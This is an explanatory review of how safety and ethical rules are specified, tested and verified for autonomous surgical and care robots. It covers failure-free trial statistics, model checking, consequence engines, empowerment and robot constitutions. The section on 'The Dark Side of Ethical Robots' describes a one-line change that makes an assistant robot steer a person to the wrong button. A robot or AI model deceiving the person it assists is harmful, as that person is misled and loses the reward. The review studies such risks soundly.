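| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

A robot that fails one time in four could still complete ten operations without a failure. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, engineers need 2,995 trials without a failure, which would take more than a year at eight operations a day. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure.

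A robot also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 1,000 operations has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. Three thousand operations on healthy pigs are weak evidence about patients with inflamed gallbladders, and 3,000 repetitions with the same tissue model are not independent. The engineers must also notice every failure, although a bowel burn may not show until days later. If they then change the software in a way that could affect safety, they can't simply add the old trials to the new ones.

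Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but a simulator can reproduce only the failures that its designers have included. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judge that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that autonomous robots are correct. For example, the skull-base robot's flaw appeared where boundaries met at an acute angle, and thousands of trials with other arrangements would have missed it.

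### Errors in perception and in the model

A proof or an exhaustive search can guarantee that a robot's decisions follow its rules, but it doesn't improve the information behind those decisions. Suppose engineers prove that a robot never clips a duct until software has confirmed the critical view of safety. If the confirmation came from the video monitor described in the previous section, at its usual threshold, the robot would still obey its rule every time, but it would go ahead in about one in ten of the cases where the view was inadequate.

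The patient and the people nearby are also harder to model than the robot. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) notes that most formal verification in robotics focuses on the robot and its internal structure. Pore and colleagues had to assume that scans before the operation would show where the organs and the tumour were, and the fat their robot lifted behaved as the simulator's designers expected. A person with dementia may do things that don't appear in four days of records from one healthy resident. Trials with real patients or residents don't require a model of them, but they cover only the kinds of people who took part.

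Engineers can reduce the problem by deliberately putting errors into the model. In the Care-O-bot study, for example, they could let the sofa sensor register a person when the sofa is empty. The model checker would then trace the consequences of every false reading and show which properties no longer hold. The search would take longer and would still cover only the errors someone had thought to include.

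## Robots built to reason from general ethical principles

Task-level rules have a similar limit, because they cover only the situations that someone anticipated. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how computers could make ethical decisions, have tried to overcome this limit by building robots that use general principles to choose their actions.

### The argument from unforeseen cases

The case for general principles runs as follows:

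1. No finite list of task-level rules covers every situation.
2. A robot that works among people for long enough will meet a situation outside its list.
3. A general principle still applies in that situation.
4. A robot therefore needs a general principle as well as its list.

The first two premises are hard to deny. If a situation that the rules don't cover comes up in a household once every 2,000 hours, a care robot that is always on will face about four such situations a year.

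The third premise is true in one sense and doubtful in another. Suppose a pan catches fire near a home robot whose designers never considered fires. A person could use "prevent harm" to judge what the robot did, so the principle applies in that sense. But the robot can use the principle only if it can detect the fire, connect fire with harm, and do something that helps. Its designers probably gave it none of these abilities.

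In an example from *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), someone asks a robot in a care home to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. A rule to fetch what people ask for and a ban on fetching cigarettes don't settle whether the robot should fetch a closed bag. The paper says a service robot cannot be truly ethical unless it explicitly deliberates about the implications of its actions. It says the robot should refuse a request that leads to bad consequences, explain why, and suggest an alternative if it can. The paper also names medication, wallets and medical records as items that could cause trouble, which seems to be the start of another list of items that need their own rules.

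Defenders of task-level rules can reply that one more rule completes any list, by telling the robot to go to a safe state and call a person whenever no other rule covers the situation. The person then supplies the general principles and the experience to apply them. This reply depends on the robot detecting that its rules don't fit, and the care robot that treated an unconscious person's silence as a refusal would not have detected that.

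The harm from waiting for a person also depends on how soon that person can take over. Suppose a patient is losing 5 millilitres of blood per second. If the surgeon is standing at the table and needs ten seconds, the patient loses 50 millilitres, which does little harm to an adult with about 5 litres of blood. If the surgeon is supervising several robots from another building and needs five minutes, the patient loses 1.5 litres and may die.

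Slow handover to a person is a good reason to want a robot that can act alone for a while, but not necessarily one that acts on a general principle. A designer who knows that help may take five minutes can write a task-level rule for those minutes, such as to press a swab against the bleeding point. The hospital can also require a surgeon to be in the room whenever the robot is used. General principles are needed only when nobody foresaw the situation, it can't wait for a person, and the robot can still perceive and improve it.

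### Duties learned from ethicists' verdicts

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began with duties instead of a single ban on harm. They treat each duty as "prima facie", which means that it holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in the circumstances. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they list duties for a robot that assists elderly people:

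- respect the patient's autonomy
- follow the doctor's instructions, including reminders about medication
- avoid harm to the patient
- look for signs that the patient is incapacitated
- offer to do tasks for the patient
- stay charged enough to work.

The difficult part is deciding which duty should take priority when two conflict. The Andersons derive this rule from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action, rather than writing it themselves. They collect these cases and use inductive logic programming, the method described earlier for learning rules from examples, to find a principle that fits all the verdicts.

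When the robot is working, its software turns sensor data into a table of possible actions, with a value for each duty. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz explain in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the software uses the learned principle to compare two actions at a time and determine whether the first is ethically preferable. It then uses these comparisons to sort the actions, and the robot performs the top one.

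Suppose a resident refuses a tablet. The scores below are invented for illustration and range from −2 (a serious violation of a duty) to +2 (a strong fulfilment of it).

| Action | Avoiding harm, heart tablet | Avoiding harm, vitamin | Respecting the resident's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Remind the resident again later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Tell a nurse | +1 | 0 | −1 |

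Ethicists might agree that the robot should tell a nurse if the resident refuses the heart tablet, but accept the refusal of the vitamin. On avoiding harm, telling a nurse scores 3 points higher than accepting the refusal for the heart tablet, and the two options score the same for the vitamin. The software can fit both verdicts with a rule that a large enough advantage on avoiding harm outweighs respect for the resident's choice. The threshold could be 1, 2 or 3 points.

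Suppose further cases narrow the required advantage to 2 points. Under the resulting principle, the robot compares two actions and prefers the one that scores at least 2 points higher on avoiding harm. If neither does, it prefers the one that better respects the resident's choice. For the heart tablet, telling a nurse scores 3 points higher on avoiding harm than accepting the refusal and 2 points higher than reminding the resident, so the robot tells a nurse. For the vitamin, no action has an advantage on avoiding harm, so the robot accepts the refusal.

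The robot can also apply the principle to a drug that was in none of the ethicists' cases, as long as someone has scored it. It can justify its choice by displaying the scores and the part of the principle that determined the choice, which would be useful to a nurse who disagreed.

A less obvious problem with a principle that uses thresholds is that its comparisons can go in a circle, so that no action comes out on top. Suppose just one score in the table changed, and telling a nurse about the heart tablet scored 0 on avoiding harm instead of +1. Telling a nurse would still beat accepting the refusal, by exactly 2 points. Accepting would beat reminding, because they differ by only 1 point on harm and accepting better respects the resident's choice. But reminding would now beat telling a nurse for the same reason. Designers have to check for such circles before they can rely on sorting the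 actions.

Critics of machine ethics often point out that people disagree about what a machine should do in extreme dilemmas. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the Andersons call it unfair to reject the whole field for that reason, since not every ethical dilemma is about life or death. Their argument holds for medication reminders. However, software that learns only from cases with clear answers has to extrapolate to the unclear ones. In the example, the ethicists' first two verdicts were consistent with three possible thresholds, and the robot's treatment of every case in between depended on which one the software adopted.

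Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe versions of the system for a simulated robot and a real one in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*. The system could evaluate possible actions, but Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that it could not predict what would happen next. A robot that has to prevent harm needs such predictions because the danger may come from something other than its own movements.

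### A robot that simulates its actions first

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014, *Towards an Ethical Robot*) built a robot that makes these predictions with a "consequence engine", which simulates each possible action before the robot moves. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. The software gives each predicted outcome a danger score of 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision or 10 for a fall into the hole.

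| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it would go right and risk a collision to keep the person out of the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that these rules match Asimov's First Law well, including its clause about inaction, but they don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

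The test used small wheeled robots in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for a person and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect. H turned away from obstacles, so A could divert it by driving into its path.

A camera system tracked both robots, and a laptop ran the simulator at about 600 times real speed. In the half second between updates, it could simulate the next 10 seconds for each of 30 possible actions. The simulation had H continue in a straight line at the same speed. H's actual movement differed slightly, but each update corrected the prediction.

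Robot A diverted robot H from the hole in every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. The researchers then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved both robots 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times.

In a blog post describing the videos, Winfield (2014) writes that A had enough time to save one robot. A would start towards one, detect that the other was also in danger, and turn towards that one instead, which Winfield calls dithering. The engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of which rescue it had begun, so A could keep changing direction until it was too late to save either robot. When A did save one, it was usually because small differences in the starting positions and times had made one danger appear first.

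The researchers considered a rule for choosing between H and H2 but left it out, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. That is reasonable for a rule that decides whose life matters more, but A mainly needed to finish the rescue it had started, and an engineer can write a rule for that without ranking anyone. Even if A had chosen by tossing a coin once and kept to the result, it would probably have saved at least one robot in most of the 14 failed runs.

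### What researchers have proved about ethical choices

Researchers can use model checking, the exhaustive search described in the previous section, to find out whether a robot's choices always follow its stated priorities. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, modelled the rescue on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

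The model checker could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and a person. It did prove that a person never fell in if the robot had identified them as in danger and could reach them by a safe path. The first person was always safe, but the second fell in 71.9% of the time.

The robot saved the first person because of its route to an unrelated goal, not because its ethical rule favoured that person. It first moved to the corner closest to that goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person. A robot that picked at random among equally good squares would have produced a different result.

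Dennis and colleagues also checked the software's choice of action without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the person or the robot falling into the hole, and the person or the robot colliding with something. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 in all. Using a model checker, they proved that the software chose an action that would put the person in the hole only when every other action would too.

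Dennis and colleagues list several limitations. The software looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless step that leaves only harmful options afterwards. It gives an outcome the same score in every context, which is too simple for a household robot that must balance privacy against reporting a problem. It also always puts people before the robot, so the robot can't come slightly too close to someone even to avoid its own destruction. The priorities come from outside the software, and the proof doesn't show that they are good.

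Bremner and colleagues went further by checking the decision rules of a working robot. They used two humanoid NAO robots, one of which again stood in for a person. The other had software that generated possible actions, simulated them, compared the results and logged the reasons for its choices. The researchers used Asimov's laws as a test code, though they acknowledge the laws' shortcomings. For the First Law, the software calculated how close each action would let the person come to an object marked as dangerous. For the Second, it calculated how close the robot would come to the place it had been told to go, and for the Third, how close the robot would come to the dangerous object.

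| Demonstration | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its own goal was the dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| Obedience | The person ordered it to the dangerous object | Went there |
| Rescue | The person was walking towards the dangerous object | Blocked the person, then went to its own goal |
| Rescue despite an order | The same, but the person had ordered the robot to the dangerous object | Blocked the person, then obeyed |
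| Rescue with extra rules | The person was still far from danger | Chose a blocking point that gave it more time to wait |

The paper shows one run of each demonstration and describes it as typical of several runs. The robots walked at about 2 and 4 cm per second, so the software had much more time than it would if someone were falling.

The model checker then examined every possible combination of inputs to the decision rules. With two options, it took less than a minute to prove each of three properties, one for each law. The property for the First Law was that the robot never selects an option that endangers the person when the other option would leave the person safer. With three options, the researchers stopped the search after a week. They tried again, assuming that the comparisons never form a circle like the one in the altered medication example. Each proof then took between 64 and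 76 hours and covered about 1.7 million states.

The robot chose among five options in the rescue demonstrations, but the verification covered no more than three. The result probably extends to five, because each property compares only two options at a time. The verification also did not check whether the calculated distances were correct. If the cameras had confused the two objects, the robot would have guided the person towards the wrong one and still satisfied all three properties. Bremner and colleagues accept this, and say that verification can establish that a robot acts for the right reasons but not that it always does the right thing.

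*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a design that is closer to the argument from unforeseen cases. The design assumes that the machine behaves ethically in normal operation. When something unexpected happens, planning or learning software proposes new courses of action, and a separate module chooses among them using principles whose order depends on the context. For an early version, the team proved that the machine never carries out a plan it has classified as unethical if it has an ethical one. If every plan breaks some principle, it chooses the least unethical. These proofs concern a hypothetical system and don't show that it would classify a new plan correctly, which is the hard part of an unforeseen case.

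It is also unclear what else researchers should try to prove. They can check that safety or a legal requirement always overrides other considerations, or that the robot makes the accepted choice in well-studied scenarios. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct, because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They ask other researchers to help develop a more systematic approach.

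### A small change that turns help into harm

A robot that can predict how to help someone can also predict how to work against them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two NAO robots playing a guessing game. One played a person and had to choose between two buttons, only one of which earned a reward. The other acted as an assistant that knew the right button and pointed to it when the "person" headed for the wrong one.

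The researchers then changed a single line of the assistant's program. In one version, the assistant took the reward for itself. In another, it directed the "person" to the wrong button and gained nothing. The code that predicted the player's movements stayed the same.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics casts serious doubt on whether safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. Manufacturers could encrypt the rules or make the robot confirm them with a secure server, but they expect neither measure to stop a determined attacker. They also recommend against letting users adjust the ethical settings. Other designs, such as the one in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), make these settings adjustable.

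Task-level rules are also vulnerable to small changes. An attacker could change 2 mm to 0 mm in a virtual fixture, but this would only remove a protection, and the surgeon could still avoid the vessel. The corrupted assistant, by contrast, used its predictions to make the player lose. If such a robot tried to hit someone, a separate runtime monitor would limit the damage by enforcing limits on speed and force. It would not stop the robot from giving bad advice, because pointing at the wrong button does not exceed those limits.

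### Empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose a principle that doesn't require anyone to define harm. Empowerment measures how much a person or robot can influence what they will later sense. Its formula is

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is the situation that the person or robot senses afterwards, and *I* is the amount of information, in bits, that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions with different probabilities. If each sequence of actions always leads to the same result, *E* is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations that the person can bring about.

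Suppose a resident in a wheelchair can reach eight places within a minute. The resident's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a robot parks in the doorway and leaves only two places within reach, the resident's empowerment drops to 1 bit. If the resident tips over and can't move, only one situation is possible, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A robot that tries to keep the resident's empowerment high will therefore stay out of the doorway and try to prevent the fall, even if no programmer has written a rule about doorways or falls.

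Salge and Polani apply empowerment in three ways, each with an aim similar to one of Asimov's laws. The robot protects the person's empowerment (First Law), responds to the person's actions (Second Law), and protects its own empowerment (Third Law). It doesn't need to understand language, and the same formula works for robots with very different bodies. The paper supports the idea with proof-of-principle scenarios.

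This principle is the most general that researchers have tried, but it fits medicine badly. A patient under anaesthesia has no influence over anything, so a robot that looked two hours ahead would never let a two-hour operation begin. It would have to look far enough ahead to include the recovery. With only five possible actions at each step, there are almost 10 million sequences of 10 steps and about 95 trillion of 20, so no computer could check every possible sequence for a month.

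The measure also counts options without regard to what the person wants. Being able to wheel into a broom cupboard adds as much as being able to reach the telephone, if each leads to a different situation. Designers can limit the count to situations that matter, but they must then decide which ones do.

### Three cases

The robot from the earlier example is freeing a gallbladder with a cautery hook when a vessel starts to bleed somewhere it isn't working. Under task-level rules, it switches off the current, holds the tissue still and calls the surgeon. A robot with a consequence engine would compare waiting, pressing on the vessel and burning it closed. To do that, it would need a simulator that could predict how the blood would flow and which structures lay beneath it, whereas Winfield's simulator only had to predict the motion of a robot driving in a straight line.

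If the simulator is wrong, the robot may burn the bile duct when it intervenes, so stopping is better when the surgeon is at the table. When the surgeon is minutes away, a robot that can press on the vessel would be better than one that waits. But it could do so only if its designers had given it a way to recognise bleeding and a model of what pressure does. Designers who had done that would have foreseen the case and could have written a rule for it.

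When a patient refuses medication, a task-level rule might be "remind the patient once more after 15 minutes, then tell a nurse if the drug is on this list". The Andersons' method would instead apply a principle that weighs duties. But with two duties, three actions and a fixed set of drugs, an engineer could work out the robot's choice for every drug in advance and print the choices as a list, much like a set of task-level rules. The principle still has advantages, because it treats similar drugs consistently and a new drug needs only a score. Like the principles behind SLEEC rules, it may be most useful to the people who write the list.

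*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* describes a harder version, the "Medication Dilemma". The resident postpones a reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot's sensor indicates that the resident has not taken the medicine. The resident may have refused, forgotten or dropped the tablet, or the sensor may be wrong. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the robot cannot find out which is true by weighing duties. It can offer another reminder that leaves the resident free to choose. Asking what happened would also help, and a task-level rule can require the robot to ask.

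Under empowerment, the robot's response would depend on how far ahead its designers programmed it to look. Pressing the resident to take the tablet reduces their control now but may give them more years in which to do things. A competent person's right to refuse doesn't depend on how far ahead the robot looks.

A care-home robot might find two residents on the floor at opposite ends of a corridor. The general principle that both matter is correct, but it doesn't determine which one the robot should go to first. Dennis and colleagues' 2015 software adds up the danger to everyone, so it would favour saving two people over saving one. When the totals are equal, their model breaks the tie using the robot's route to its goal.

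A task-level rule could be "call the staff, go to the nearer person and stay until someone takes over". This might send the robot to a resident with a bruised knee while the other has stopped breathing, so the rule needs an exception for anyone who doesn't respond. Hospitals handle the same problem with triage, which sorts patients by urgency using agreed criteria. Doctors base these criteria on general principles about saving lives and treating people fairly. They set the criteria in advance because they can't debate the principles while patients wait, and a robot has even less reason to attempt that debate during an emergency.

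### How general were these principles?

Each of the robots needed a definition of harm, or a substitute for one, that its designers had chosen.

| System | What the software evaluated |
|---|---|
| The Andersons' eldercare robot | How well each action fulfilled a fixed set of duties |
| Winfield and colleagues' robot | Falls into a marked square and collisions |
| Bremner and colleagues' robot | Distance from a marked object |
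| Vanderelst and Winfield's robot | Whether the player reached the right button |
| Salge and Polani's proposal | How many different situations someone could bring about |

The first four definitions are specific to the task. The Andersons say their method produces a principle "for a machine that functions in a particular domain". Similarly, Winfield writes on the robotics site Robohub that what the consequence engine treats as bad depends on what the designers are building, and could mean unsafe, unethical or forbidden by a standard such as ISO 13482. He also describes the engine as a governor that determines what the robot should not do. As described, it has much in common with a runtime monitor that looks ten seconds ahead.

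These systems were still general in some ways. The same program could protect a person from a hole, a hot stove or a staircase once someone had marked it as dangerous. The robots also chose where to intercept a moving person, so nobody had to list every path the person might take, which is an advantage over a rule that specifies a fixed position. But the designers had built in interception as the response. Winfield and colleagues added a function that drew the robot towards anyone in danger, and Bremner and colleagues designed their planner to propose points on the person's path because they expected blocking to work.

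None of the rescue experiments tested an unforeseen case. The hole and the dangerous object were in the software from the start, and Winfield and colleagues state that their robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings. The experiments show that a robot can apply an order of priorities to dangers its designers have described, but the argument for general principles depends on a robot also being able to recognise dangers they did not describe.

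Two more recent papers pursue that goal differently. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) include both Asimov's original three laws and the later four-law version among their "constitutions", or sets of written principles for robots. The laws remain in ordinary English, so a language model has to interpret "harm" in each new situation, whereas Bremner and colleagues replaced the word with a distance. A model that has learned from human writing about fires may connect a burning pan with injury even if the robot's designers never considered one. However, the designers no longer have a decision rule short enough for a model checker to search.

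## Rules for robots that learn their behaviour

If the surgeons in the training recordings always clipped before cutting, the robot will probably do so too. Its learned policy consists of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the ones that produce this behaviour or test them separately from everything else the network has learned. In an ordinary program, the same rule would take up a line or two that a programmer could find and change.

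Designers can still influence such a robot by changing what it learns from. Pore and colleagues, for example, penalised a network for leaving its workspace, which made violations rarer but did not end them. Designers can also put ordinary software around the policy to alter or stop the robot's movements, or write principles and rely on a language model to interpret them.

### Eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to imitate people doing the clipping and cutting in a gallbladder removal. Every three seconds, one neural network uses the latest five endoscope pictures to select an instruction in English, such as "place second clip on left tube". If it detects a mistake, it selects a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A second network turns the instruction and the camera pictures into about two seconds of movement.

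According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the team recorded about 17 hours of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders and divided the work into 17 steps. The article reports roughly 16,000 labelled sequences, while the team's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives about 18,000 demonstrations. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

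The team tested the robot on eight gallbladders that it had not trained on. It completed all 17 steps on every one without anyone taking over, though people loaded the clips and changed the tools when it paused. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. In one case the clip applier moved toward both tubes, and the first network redirected it to one of them.

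Kim and colleagues argue that designers should expect small mistakes and build robots that recover from them, instead of trying to prevent every error. This works well when a clip applier misses its target, because the robot can try again, but not when the robot cuts the wrong duct. Rules about the order of steps matter most just before a step that nobody can undo. In this experiment, the robot paused before cutting so that someone could fit the scissors, and a hospital could require staff to check the clips first.

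The gallbladders came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, although the team used red dye to imitate blood in one demonstration. In a separate comparison with a surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer. The robot and the surgeon used instruments that imitated clipping and cutting but left the tissue intact, so that both could work on the same tissue.

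Eight successes are also consistent with a high failure rate. By the formula for failure-free trials given earlier, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. Counting steps instead of operations leads to the same figure. With 8 × 17 = 136 steps, the bound is 2.2% per step, but an operation succeeds only if all 17 steps do. If each step fails 2.2% of the time, independently of the others, about 31% of operations fail.

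### Learned policies in living animals

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned policy on live rabbits. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits, about 135 minutes in all. They then used the policy to control two robotic arms operating on four other rabbits. In three, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut through it with an electric current in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week.

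The surgeon, rather than the policy, selected each phase of the operation by pressing a key, and so in effect gave permission for the cut. Yee and colleagues had trained software to recognise the phase from the video, but they did not use it for this because it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time with the endoscope used on the rabbits.

Nor did the team leave the electric current to the policy alone. Ordinary software switched it on only when five conditions held:

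- the policy's output for the current exceeded a threshold
- the policy had requested the current twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed
- someone had armed the system
- the operator's interlock allowed it.

Another rule stopped the robot if the shaft of an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from the point where it entered the body. The largest deviation under the policy's control was 0.84 mm.

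Yee and colleagues report that the jaws were closed in all 108 measurements taken while the current was on. Since the software blocked the current when the jaws were open, this result shows that the rule worked but is little evidence of what the policy had learned. None of the five conditions concerns the tissue between the jaws, so all five could still have held if the policy had grasped a loop of bowel instead of the appendix.

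To choose a policy design, the team tested 31 candidates in a simulator, with 16 runs each. One series of designs differed only in how much of the image-processing network the training could change. As that share grew, the average error in predicting the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the proportion of runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A policy can thus match a surgeon's recordings more accurately yet behave more dangerously when it controls the instruments, because its own small errors move the instruments to positions the surgeon never reached.

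Counting violations alone would also have been misleading, because one large model broke the 10 mm limit in only 12% of runs but never closed the jaws on the tissue. Yee and colleagues therefore chose the design that most often completed the approach without a violation.

Even if the fourth rabbit is left out because the policy never took control, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

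In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) used learning only for perception. Their robot moves the endoscope for the surgeon, and did so throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs. Neural networks identify the phase of the operation, what each instrument is doing and to which tissue, and where everything is in the image. An explicit graph of expert knowledge then determines how the camera should move. People can trace each movement to the situation that led to it, and a designer who disagrees with a decision can change the graph.

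Designers can write a rule into this system, but the rule still depends on the networks' output. The networks identified the phase correctly 93.5% of the time, and some of the errors occurred when blood or smoke covered the view. A camera that moves at the wrong moment annoys the surgeon and may hide something important, but a blade that moves at the wrong moment could cut something it shouldn't.

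### Giving a surgical robot instructions in words

A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, so a surgeon could tell it a rule. In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well four such models carry out instructions in simulated keyhole surgery. They trained the models on more than 800 recorded examples and gave each 50 attempts at every task.

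| Simulated task | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | π0.5 | 78% |
| Pick up a needle | π0.5 and SmolVLA | 8% |
| Touch a target with the cautery tool | OpenVLA | 76% |
| Pick up gauze among similar objects | π0.5 | 36% |
| Pick up a needle among similar objects | π0.5 | 10% |
| Clip the correct part of a vessel | OpenVLA | 72% |
| Move an object to a given place | π0 | 56% |
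| Fetch gauze and place it on a bleeding point | π0 | 2% |

No model did well on every task. OpenVLA, which led on the cautery and clipping tasks, failed every attempt at the last two. The low scores may be largely due to the small amount of training data, since Kim and colleagues used about 20 times as many examples for a single procedure. The benchmark records only whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that clipped the right vessel after scraping the liver would count as successful.

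How the models respond to wording matters more for safety rules. When Sun and colleagues replaced "pick up" with "lift" and "touch" with "contact", π0.5 became noticeably worse at picking up gauze. More explicit instructions, such as "pick up the gauze, not the needle", also lowered its success rate, especially when they were used in training. The researchers suspect that their lightweight training method damaged the model's ability to follow language. If a surgeon added "and stay away from the artery" to an instruction, the robot might therefore perform the task worse and still not avoid the artery.

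### Software that alters or stops a movement

An outer layer doesn't require the policy to have learned the rule. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AEGIS, which applies a control barrier function to the output of a vision-language-action model.

The barrier function requires the obstacle's position, and a household robot has no scan or map that provides it. AEGIS uses a separate vision-language model, which takes the instruction and a picture and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". Other software finds that object in the picture, measures its position with depth cameras and surrounds it with an imaginary ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's gripper. The barrier function then filters each command to keep the two ellipsoids apart, which takes about a third of a millisecond.

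Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with everyday objects placed in the way. They ran 1,600 episodes, first letting the gripper only change position and then letting it rotate as well.

| Setting | Measure | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | Episodes without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Position only | Tasks completed | 50.9% | 68.1% |
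| Position and rotation | Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Position and rotation | Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter made the robot more successful as well as safer, mainly because a robot that knocks things over often buries or displaces the object it needs. But about a quarter of the episodes still included a collision. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if each ellipsoid completely encloses its object. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the software got an object's position wrong. The software also discards the outermost 20% of the measured points to remove errors, which can exclude part of a real object. The proof covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

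On the longest tasks with rotation, the filter reduced the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that after steering around an obstacle, the gripper could end up in a position rarely covered in the policy's training, such as unusually high above the table. The policy then behaved erratically and did not recover. A rule added from outside can therefore prevent one accident but put the policy in a situation it cannot handle. In a kitchen this usually means an unfinished task, but in surgery it might happen while the robot is holding tissue.

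A surgical version would also need shapes that fit more closely than ellipsoids. An artery is often attached to the tissue the robot has to cut, unlike a milk carton that stands apart from the target bowl. An ellipsoid large enough to enclose a branching vessel would also enclose the tissue between the branches, so the robot could never reach that tissue.

*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety gate that needs no map of obstacles. The two-armed robot's policy plans a short series of movements at a time, starting from random numbers. The gate makes the policy plan twice from slightly different random numbers and compares the two plans step by step. The robot follows the first plan while the two agree. At any step where they move too far apart, or the gap between them suddenly grows, the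 robot stops following the plan, takes new pictures and plans again.

In tests on artificial tissue, with 20 trials of each task with the gate and 20 without, the robot completed the needle task 12 times with the gate and 11 times without it, and cut out a piece of tissue 16 times with it and 11 times without. If the gate made no difference, chance would produce an advantage at least as large as the one in tissue cutting about 9% of the time. Without the gate, the robot followed a fixed number of steps before it looked again, and a better choice of that number would have improved its results. In a smaller comparison against the best fixed number, with 10 runs each, the gate raised successful tissue cuts only from 6 to 7 and made no difference to the last stage of the needle task.

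The gate responds to disagreement between the two plans rather than to danger. If the policy has learned to mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct, both plans will lead smoothly to the wrong duct and the gate will let them through. The gate also cannot hold the robot still, because it always allows a minimum number of steps to keep the movement from becoming jerky. Su and colleagues used separate limits on speed and workspace throughout their experiments. Those limits are ordinary task-level rules, and the gate supplements them by detecting hesitation that no distance or speed would reveal.

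### Robot constitutions

The other approach is to write rules in ordinary language and have a language model apply them. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *AutoRT* (2024), with a fleet of mobile robots in office buildings. A language model proposed tasks for the robots based on pictures of their surroundings. Its instructions included a "robot constitution", a set of rules for which tasks to reject.

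The constitution began with a version of Asimov's laws that omitted the clause about harm through inaction. More specific rules then barred the robots from attempting tasks involving people or animals and from handling sharp or electrical objects, and required them to take account of having only one arm. These rules settled much of what "do not injure a human being" leaves open, but only by excluding whole categories of tasks. A robot that follows them can tidy an office but can't operate on a patient or help one out of bed.

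In addition to using the constitution, Google DeepMind made the robots stop when the force on their joints exceeded a limit, and had a person with an off-switch keep them in sight.

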